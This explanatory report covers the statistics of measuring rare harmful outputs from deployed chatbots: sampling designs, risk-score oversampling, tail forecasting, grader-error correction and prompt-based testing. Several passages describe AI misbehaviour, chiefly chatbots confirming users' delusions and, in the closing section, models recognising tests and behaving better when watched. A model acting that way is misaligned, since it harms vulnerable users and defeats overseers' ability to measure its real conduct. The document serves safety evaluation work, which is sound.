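A result of zero is even less useful for comparing two models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a model trained to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no insecure code before or after the training, so both failure rates were below 0.15 percent, and nobody could tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

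A single odd reply is easy to overlook, so spotting a kind of misbehavior that nobody has defined yet takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out new types only at rates above 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the 3/n limit for a harm that graders already know to look for.

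The 3/n limit also applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Several turns from one user

The formulas so far assume that the sampler draws individual turns at random from the log. An evaluator may instead draw users and read several turns from each, for example to estimate the harm rate per user. Each turn then adds less information, because a user who has received one harmful output is more likely than other users to receive another. If the evaluator reads m turns from every user, the design effect is

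1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one user's turns are. For a rare harm, ρ is close to the chance that another of a user's turns is harmful, given that one is.

With 20 turns per user and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A sample of 250,000 turns from 12,500 users then gives about as much information as 128,000 turns drawn independently. The relative standard error rises from 10 to 14 percent for hate and from 33 to 46 percent for self-harm. A company could estimate ρ from its own logs, or use the jackknife, which accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of ρ.

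Heavy users make the loss larger than it would be if every user had the average number of turns. Suppose half the sampled users have one turn and half have 39, and the evaluator reads every turn. The average is still 20 turns per user, but nearly all the turns come from the users with 39, and the design effect rises to about 2.9.

Reading one turn per user removes the clustering by user, but the sample then needs weights, as it does with one turn per conversation. In the same population, light users produce 2.5 percent of the turns but would supply half of the sample, so the analyst weights each sampled turn by the number of turns its user had.

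Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each turn's weight. In this example it is 53 percent of the actual sample, so the uneven weights waste almost half of the labels. The sampler can avoid the loss by drawing users in proportion to their number of turns and then taking one turn at random from each. Users with more turns are then more likely to be drawn, but each of their turns is less likely to be taken, so every turn has the same overall chance of selection. NAEP balances the chances of selecting schools and students in the same way.

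### Reading risky turns more often

Language models can grade hundreds of thousands of turns, but a sample of 20,000 is more realistic if people do the grading or the company wants to limit how many conversations anyone reads. At a rate of 39 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, a simple random sample of 20,000 turns would contain about eight harmful outputs, and the estimated rate would have a relative standard error of 36 percent.

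A risk score can improve on this. Many companies already run a low-compute classifier over their traffic that rates how likely each turn is to be harmful. The sampler can read high-scoring turns more often and weight each turn by the inverse of its chance of selection, as NAEP does with the groups it oversamples. Because the score affects only which turns the sampler reads, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every turn has some chance of selection.

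Suppose the classifier marks 1 percent of turns as high-risk, and these contain 80 percent of the harmful outputs. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels between strata so that the variance is as small as possible. The labels in each stratum should be proportional to

share of turns × √( p(1 − p) ),

where p is the harm rate in that stratum. For this example, Neyman allocation gives:

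| | High-risk turns | All other turns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns | 1% | 99% |
| Share of harmful outputs | 80% | 20% |
| Harm rate per 100,000 turns | 3,120 | 7.9 |
| Labels, out of 20,000 | 3,304 | 16,696 |
| Expected harmful outputs in the sample | 103 | 1.3 |
| Share of the variance | 17% | 83% |

The relative standard error falls from 36 to 19 percent. A simple random sample would need about 70,000 labels to match that. Dividing the labels evenly between the strata would give 23 percent, and dividing them in proportion to traffic would give 35 percent, which is hardly better than using no strata.

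The harmful outputs that the classifier missed are a fifth of the total but account for five-sixths of the remaining variance, because the sample contains only one or two of them and each represents about 20 times as many turns as a case from the high-risk stratum. A classifier that put 95 percent of harmful outputs in the top 1 percent of turns would reduce the relative standard error to 11 percent.

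About 27 percent of the time, the sample will contain no harmful output from the low-risk stratum. The estimate will then be around 31 per 100,000 instead of 39, about a fifth too low. The usual formula will treat that stratum as free of harm and give a relative standard error of only 10 percent, which is lower than if the sample had included a harmful output from it. The 3/n rule should therefore be applied to the low-risk stratum, since finding no harmful outputs in 16,696 turns still allows up to 18 more per 100,000.

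Neyman's formula also requires the harm rate in each stratum, which is what the survey is meant to estimate. Rough values are enough because the variance changes slowly near the best allocation, and a small pilot can supply them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead forms strata from a judge model's confidence scores and uses that model's own labels to estimate how uncertain each stratum is. Under Neyman allocation, someone is about 20 times as likely to read a high-risk turn, which is often sensitive, as any other turn.

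### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has run a survey of this type every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The survey estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy, so an item that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw.

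Each item's sampling weight is

views × (score^γ + ε).

The company's safety classifiers produce the score. The exponent γ (gamma), which Pinterest sets to 1, controls how much a higher score raises an item's chance of selection. The small constant ε ensures that low-scoring items can still be selected, and items without a score get a substitute such as the day's median. The computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. This produces a weighted random sample in one pass, without holding tens of millions of items in memory. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the analysts divide each item's views by its chance of selection to correct for the oversampling of risky items.

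According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper on experiments, the risk scores are heavily skewed toward low values, so a sample weighted by views alone would contain few risky items. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, weighting by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 for the same number of labels.

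Leaning harder on the score eventually backfires. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5 percent were violations, and drew samples of 10,000 at several values of γ:

- Going from γ = 0 (views only) to γ = 1 made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower.
- At γ = 2 it was about 15 percent narrower still, but the effective sample size had fallen to 8 percent of the labels.
- At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

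The weights explain the last result. With γ = 4, an item scored 0.1 is about 6,600 times less likely to be sampled than an item scored 0.9 with the same number of views. If the low-scored item is sampled and proves to be a violation, it counts 6,600 times as much and outweighs everything else. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

They also made the simulated classifier less accurate, as happens when content changes but the classifier isn't updated. The estimates stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth on average. The intervals widened by 27 percent when the deterioration was moderate and by 63 percent when it was severe.

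In typical configurations, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day per policy area. It can detect relative changes of 5.0 to 6.5 percent between one week's average and another's. Those percentages assume that errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues treat as a best case. They found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labeling and shifts in what people post matter more from day to day than sampling error, and labeling more items does not fix either.

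An AI company could adopt most of this design. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the weight would depend only on the risk score, not on the number of views. The company could also use one daily sample for many breakdowns, as Pinterest does when its analysts compute results by country or by part of the app. Pinterest's system does not yet measure the share of users who saw at least one violation. That would require sampling users first and then views within each user, which Dobi and colleagues leave to future work. Outsiders know how well the method performs, but Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

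### Harms too rare for any sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues give this case as a limit of their method and suggest oversampling conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This still requires the data to contain harmful outputs that a classifier can find.

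Evaluators can learn more from each message by drawing many replies to it, because language models choose their words partly at random and a log records only one reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

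Every query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random reply to it is harmful. The harm rate is the average of these probabilities over all the queries that users send. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but measuring that probability reveals the remaining risk of a harmful reply.

**Extrapolating from the riskiest queries.** Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast the worst queries in a much larger deployment. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

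log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecaster fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to rarer queries.

Suppose that the riskiest 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Going ten times further into the tail divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. The straight line implies that the next two tenfold steps do the same, giving exponents of −2.67 and −1.78. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.2 percent for a one-in-10,000 query and 1.7 percent for a one-in-100,000 query. A deployment with 100,000 queries can be expected to include one of the latter, even though no query in a test of 1,000 had a probability close to 1.7 percent.

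Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72 percent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look safe.

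The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it, either of which would break the assumption. The test set must also be large enough for its ten highest scores to lie on the straight part of the curve, and the line fitted to them depends heavily on which high-scoring queries happen to be in the set. The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six.

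The forecaster also needs the elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model produces one particular harmful answer. This is quick but ignores every other way of wording the same answer.

**Sampling from an unsafe copy.** Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability itself, using a technique called importance sampling. They make a version of the model that misbehaves often, draw replies from it, and correct for the difference. To build the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference back in while it writes. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x and q(x) is the unsafe version's, the estimate from k replies is

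(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful replies.

The ratio is an inverse-probability correction like the one for oversampled turns. Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in five, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version. About 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version would be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful replies.

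In the experiments, this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. It can fail when the unsafe version misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the unsafe version produces no more often than the original does. A run of 500 replies will include none of that kind about 97.5 percent of the time, and the estimate will be half as large as it should be. In the remaining runs, one such reply counts in full and raises the estimate to about 20 times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Harmful outputs that a risk classifier misses cause the same problem.

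Angell and colleagues reduce the danger by blending the unsafe version of the model with the original, so that every reply the original could give remains possible. Their method also requires the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm (a separate problem), and examples of the harm for building the unsafe version. Those examples may be hard to find when the harm is very rare.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights by training and need no examples of the harm. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but tested only two small models and events that a computer could verify, such as particular words appearing. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse the change to make failures common. With about 1,000 labels per estimate, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000,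 and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. They approach a rare event in stages, for example by first finding replies longer than one limit, then replies longer than a higher one. If a tenth of cases pass each stage, five stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. This works for excessive length, which comes in degrees, but is harder to apply to a harm that is either present or absent. Their prompts are also artificial, and they warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in deployment.

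Importance sampling of replies has a similar limit, because it gives the probability for one prompt at a time. To estimate a product's harm rate, an evaluator would have to average these probabilities over a representative sample of real prompts, which Angell and colleagues call a valuable next step. Their results suggest that the average would be unstable. They reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from five in a trillion to 0.15 percent. If one wording in 25 has a probability of 0.15 percent and the others are near zero, the average is 6 per 100,000, but a sample that misses that wording will give an estimate close to zero.

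## How outputs are judged harmful, and how judging errors are corrected

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. Graders make mistakes, and when a harm is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the harmful outputs. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the grader keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

### Harmful outputs, risk and actual harm

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the neighbors are spying through the television, and the chatbot replies that they certainly are. The reply is a harmful output if it meets a written definition, such as "confirms a paranoid belief". It creates a risk that the user will hold the belief more firmly. Harm occurs if the user acts on the belief, for example by confronting the neighbors. A transcript contains the reply but seldom shows what the user did next.

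In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues distinguished risk from outcome. They consider people disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A user's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

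Researchers drew 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer app between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting that they had sent a message Claude wrote.

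| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | User relies on Claude for moral judgments throughout | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.5% | none found |
| Actions | User hands Claude decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

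The figures for moderate or severe potential are the number of conversations that the researchers later grouped by theme, divided by the sample size. They suggest that about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's view of reality showed signs that this had happened. For actions, the share was about one in 50. Sharma and colleagues say their rates of actual disempowerment are probably lower bounds, since users may regret an action without telling Claude, or may never realize they were misled. Most users who showed signs of a distorted belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

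### Written definitions and graders

A grader's definition has to settle borderline cases, and how it settles them affects the rate. On Sharma and colleagues' scale for actions, Claude writing a student's ethics midterm counts as mild, but writing a science midterm doesn't count because the topic doesn't involve the student's values.

Williams and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade ChatGPT for 20 categories of misbehavior. For each category, the model received a prompt with fixed instructions and labeled only the last reply in the conversation. At Pinterest, the grading model receives the item and an expert-reviewed policy description, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

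Before launching a measurement, Dobi and colleagues validate the grader by testing it on examples that policy experts have labeled. They also compare its prevalence estimate with one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. Repeated checks are necessary because graders differ. In one policy area, the share of violations that Claude Opus 4.6 caught was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. Switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the measured prevalence even if the content stayed the same.

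Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the same tests, a majority vote of three reviewers wrongly flagged fewer acceptable items than a single reviewer did, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. The calculations below treat human labels as correct, which is reasonable only if several trained people agree on them.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a human check of a safety grader on 855 responses from AI agents. The grader flagged 79 of the 83 unsafe responses and 35 of the 772 safe ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 95 percent, and 69 percent of its flags were correct.

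That last figure depends on how common unsafe responses are, and they made up a tenth of this test set. In traffic with 39 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 4,600 of every 100,000 turns, and fewer than 1 percent of those flags would be correct.

### Why false alarms dominate

A much better grader still has trouble at that rate. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, 100,000 turns give:

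- 39 harmful outputs, of which the grader flags about 35;
- 99,961 harmless outputs, of which it flags about 100.

The grader flags 135 turns, of which only 26 percent are harmful. It misses a tenth of the harmful outputs, which lowers the count by four, but it also flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, which raises the count by 100. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to minimize false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable. Graders in safety tests often overcount harm too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the graders substantially overstated how often attacks on models succeeded.

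Pinterest's experts usually find that wrongly flagged items are close to violating policy. A rate inflated by these items still reflects content that some users would rather not see, but it overstates how much content meets the definition of harmful.

The rate of 39 per 100,000 for hateful replies counts replies that a grader flagged, and Williams and colleagues note that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so a low flagged rate limits how many there can be. Leaving sampling error aside, the grader's specificity on ChatGPT traffic must have been at least 99.96 percent for hateful replies and, with 3.7 flags per 100,000, at least 99.996 percent for self-harm. But the flagged rate alone can't show whether most of the flags were right or nearly all were wrong.

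A small validation set can't show how often a grader wrongly rates conversations as severe when that rating is rare. Sharma and colleagues tested their grader on 50 conversations, which one person rated on seven scales. The grader matched the person's rating exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the grader follows the scales, but weak evidence about a category it assigns to 0.076 percent of conversations. Even if it had wrongly rated none of the 50 as severe, by the 3/n rule it could still do so in up to 6 percent of conversations.

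The 50 conversations also differed from ordinary traffic. They were in English, came from users who had submitted feedback, and included extra severe cases. The screening model let through 22 percent of feedback conversations but only 7 percent of ordinary ones, so error rates from one group may not apply to the other. Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as high-precision estimates.

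### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The flagged rate is

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

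With 135 flags per 100,000 outputs, the corrected rate is (0.00135 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00035 / 0.899, or about 39 per 100,000.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity the evaluator assumes. Suppose the true rate is 39 harmful turns per 100,000 and the grader's specificity is 99.95 percent. The grader then flags about 85 turns per 100,000, of which 50 are false alarms. An evaluator who assumes a specificity of 99.9 percent subtracts 100 false alarms and gets a corrected rate of −17 per 100,000. If the specificity is really 99.9 percent and the evaluator assumes 99.95, the corrected rate is 95. Assuming a sensitivity of 80 percent when it is really 90 is a much larger error, but it only changes the corrected rate to 44.

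Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language-model graders. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates as well as in the flagged rate. They also use a small pilot set of human labels to decide how many correct and how many incorrect answers people should check. For a rare harm, nearly all the outputs people check have to be harmless ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

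*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and people checked 164 pairs. It wrongly matched three of the 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 97 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.7 to 9 percent. A rate in that range may be acceptable when measuring something common, but even the low end is far above a harm rate of 0.039 percent.

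Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It corrects the rate when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between machine and human labels approaches the smallest change the survey can detect. In the example above, false alarms are about three-quarters of the measured rate, so an evaluator following this rule would have to correct the rate.

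Comparisons between models can also mislead if the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose an old and a new model both have a true rate of 39 per 100,000, but the new model's harmless replies are easier to judge, so the grader's specificity is 99.9 percent for the old model and 99.95 percent for the new one. The flagged rate falls from 135 to 85 although the new model is no safer. Correcting both flagged rates with the old model's error rates gives 39 for the old model and −17 for the new one.

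Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in tests of two models on exam questions, where a shared correction made the more accurate model look clearly worse. For one grader, the formula's denominator was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on the other's, so the grader was barely better than chance on the first model's answers. Fiedler recommends checking the grader's error rates on each model before applying one correction to both.

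### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. A machine labels a very large sample, people label a small random part of the same traffic, and the analyst subtracts the machine's average error in the part that people labeled:

estimate = machine's rate in the large sample − (machine's rate − people's rate in the small sample).

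If the machine flags 130 turns per 100,000 in the small sample and people find only 37 per 100,000 harmful, the machine's rate is 93 per 100,000 too high there. If it flags 135 per 100,000 overall, subtracting that error gives an estimate of 135 − 93 = 42 harmful turns per 100,000.

A tuned version gives the machine less influence when its labels are poor. It starts from the people's rate and adds a fraction λ (lambda) of the difference between the machine's rates in the two samples. With λ = 0.26, the estimate is 37 + 0.26 × (135 − 130), or about 38. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that the tuned version makes the best possible use of yes-or-no labels from a random sample.

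Their formulas give the number of turns people would have to read to estimate a rate of 39 per 100,000 to within 20 percent. The table assumes that the grader's sensitivity is 90 percent and that there are enough machine labels to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | Turns people read if specificity is 99.9% | Turns people read if specificity is 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| People judge a random sample, without a grader | 246,000 | 246,000 |
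| Rogan-Gladen correction | 808,000 | 105,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 655,000 | 88,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 189,000 | 74,000 |
| People read flagged turns more often | 29,000 | 26,000 |

At 99.9 percent specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction and the untuned method are worse than using no grader, because people have to count the grader's false alarms, which outnumber the harmful outputs. The tuned method reduces the reading people would do without a grader by only about a quarter. The reduction is roughly the grader's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are right, here 0.9 × 0.26.

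In the last row, the grader's flag serves as a risk score. People read about 2,600 flagged turns to learn what share of flags are right, and about 27,000 unflagged turns to look for harm the grader missed. This design cuts the reading by almost 90% and doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity.

The weak point, as with any risk score, is the harm the score misses. About a third of the time, the 27,000 unflagged turns would contain no harmful output, and the estimate would then be about 35 instead of 39.

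### Checking the grader without reading everyone's conversations

All of these methods require people to read conversations. With the most efficient one, people are about 70 times as likely to read a flagged turn as an unflagged one.

In a pilot run by Anthropic, outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results. A badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because no one could compare the answers with the conversations.

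Questions about harm are especially prone to error. Anthropic warns the researchers in its guidance that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "no issues", Claude will name one, however minor. Such a question has a specificity of zero, since it flags every harmless conversation. The summaries can then exaggerate the problem further, for example by describing a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to ask the question only about conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. It also cautions that its published accuracy figures for the tool cover conversation topics, not judgments about Claude's behavior.

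The researchers first tried their questions on the public WildChat conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's less casual traffic. OpenAI similarly cautions that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current private ones. Although public data can reveal a badly worded question, it can't establish a grader's specificity on private traffic.

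Conversations that users agree to share are closer to the real traffic, though the people who agree may differ from those who don't. How much this matters depends on how the grader's errors are corrected. Suppose the harm rate is 10 per 100,000 among consenting users and 39 overall, and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Rogan-Gladen still gives 39 for all traffic. Prediction-powered inference gives 36, but the tuned version, with λ at 0.26, gives 17 because it relies more on the harm rate that human reviewers found in the small sample. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it remains valid when the two populations differ, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether an output is really harmful.

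That condition is hard to meet when users choose whether to share their conversations. A nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's violent scene is harmless but difficult to grade, and the people who have such conversations may be less willing to share them. If so, the sample would overstate the grader's specificity, which is the error that turned 39 into 95. A company could reduce the problem by asking a random sample of users for permission and reporting how many refused, as NAEP does with schools.

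Redacted excerpts let a company sample from everyone's traffic while showing readers less of it. Williams and colleagues' software removed account identifiers and identifying information before their graders saw any conversation, and a company could do the same for human readers. But redaction can also remove the evidence of harm, such as a private person's address that a chatbot revealed. A single reply may also look innocent when the harm built up over 50 exchanges. A company could measure how much evidence is lost by showing one group of readers full conversations, with the users' consent, and another group redacted excerpts of the same conversations.

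Splitting the harm questions among readers resembles NAEP's matrix sampling, but by itself it does little for privacy, because a reader who answers one question about a conversation sees as much of the text as a reader who answers 20. People would read 540,000 turns if each of 20 harm categories needed its own 27,000 unflagged turns, but only 27,000 if one reader answered all 20 questions about each turn. Splitting protects users only if each reader sees a different short excerpt, and short excerpts are poorly suited to judging harms that develop slowly.

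The most promising arrangement combines these remedies. Conversations that users have agreed to share work for writing the definitions and finding badly worded questions, because several people can read them in full and discuss the hard cases. The final estimate needs a random sample of all the traffic it describes, plus extra flagged turns. Redaction can limit what readers learn from that sample. Each reader should answer every harm question about the turns they see. In the hate example, people would still read about 29,000 turns, including thousands from users who never agreed to share them.

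## Testing deployments with standard or replayed prompts

An evaluator can send test prompts to deployed AI products and judge the replies without reading users' conversations. This method is the closest to NAEP, with the product as the examinee and the prompts as the test questions.

### A matrix test for 300 deployments

Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 prompts and wants to test 300 deployments. If every deployment answered every prompt, there would be 1.5 million replies to grade. Matrix sampling cuts the number to 120,000:

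- The evaluator divides the prompts into 25 blocks of 200. These form 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 different pairs.
- Each deployment receives a different pair, assigned at random, and answers 400 prompts.
- Each block belongs to 24 pairs, so 24 deployments answer each prompt.

The share of harmful replies estimates the harm rate the evaluator would have found by sending every prompt to every deployment. That rate counts all deployments equally, so to describe what users receive, the evaluator would weight each deployment by its traffic.

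Covering all 5,000 prompts matters because a few of them may cause most of the harm. Suppose the harm rate is 39 per 100,000 replies, and all the harm comes from ten prompts that each draw a harmful reply about a fifth of the time. If every deployment answered the same 400 prompts, the evaluator would have a 43 percent chance of missing all ten and finding no harm. In the matrix design, each of the ten prompts reaches 24 deployments, so the evaluator can expect about 47 harmful replies.

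The 5,000 prompts are only a sample of what users might write, and another 5,000 might include six such prompts or fifteen. Replies to the same prompt form a cluster, with a design effect of about 5.5 in this example. The estimate for all possible prompts has a relative standard error of 34 percent, compared with 15 percent if each of the 120,000 replies answered a different prompt. An evaluator who only wants the rate of a rare harm should therefore use as many prompts as possible, once each. Reusing prompts is more helpful for comparing kinds of deployments or tracking change from year to year.

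The 400 replies from each deployment are too few to score it reliably. At the average harm rate, 400 replies would contain an average of 0.16 harmful ones, so 86 percent of deployments with that rate would show none, as would 21 percent of deployments with ten times that rate. A deployment with one harmful reply would score 250 per 100,000, over six times the average, but this might be due to chance.

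This protects companies only when harms are rare, because a ranking of their products would then be mostly noise. If a failure occurs in 10 percent of replies, 400 replies are enough to estimate its rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to damage a company's reputation. Protecting companies in that case would require a rule against publishing their results, like NAEP's rule for schools.

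The test protects users' privacy when staff or a language model write the prompts, because it then uses no user's conversation. Replaying prompts from real conversations sends each user's message to 24 deployments, possibly at 24 companies, and each company may store it. More companies could then hold the messages than if one company had graded its own logs.

A test with standard prompts shows how different products respond to the same messages. It shows how often a product produces harmful outputs in actual use only if the prompts resemble what that product's users send.

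### Why difficult prompts do not measure frequency

Many safety tests use prompts chosen because they are hard to answer safely. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts, like those on its mental-health tests, do not represent average traffic. It also runs the Challenging Prompts without the product's additional safeguards, so the results measure the model alone.

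Figures that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 Thinking show how large the gap is:

| Category | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 turns in ChatGPT | Test rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
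| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |

No single factor converts the test failure rates into the rates in ChatGPT, and the test even puts violence and sexual content in the wrong order. The model failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content in the test, but in ChatGPT it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence.

For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line on log scales relating test results to measured rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The prediction for sexual content was 53.9 per 100,000, about half the measured rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the prediction was 0.7 per 100,000, compared with a measured rate of 11.4. Three points are a weak basis for a line, and a test that produces no failures provides little information for predicting a rate.

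Difficult prompts are still better for testing how a model behaves under pressure, or whether it would help with something catastrophic that almost nobody asks for. A representative sample would contain too few of those requests.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will seem safer than it is in use, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not remove this bias.

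Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

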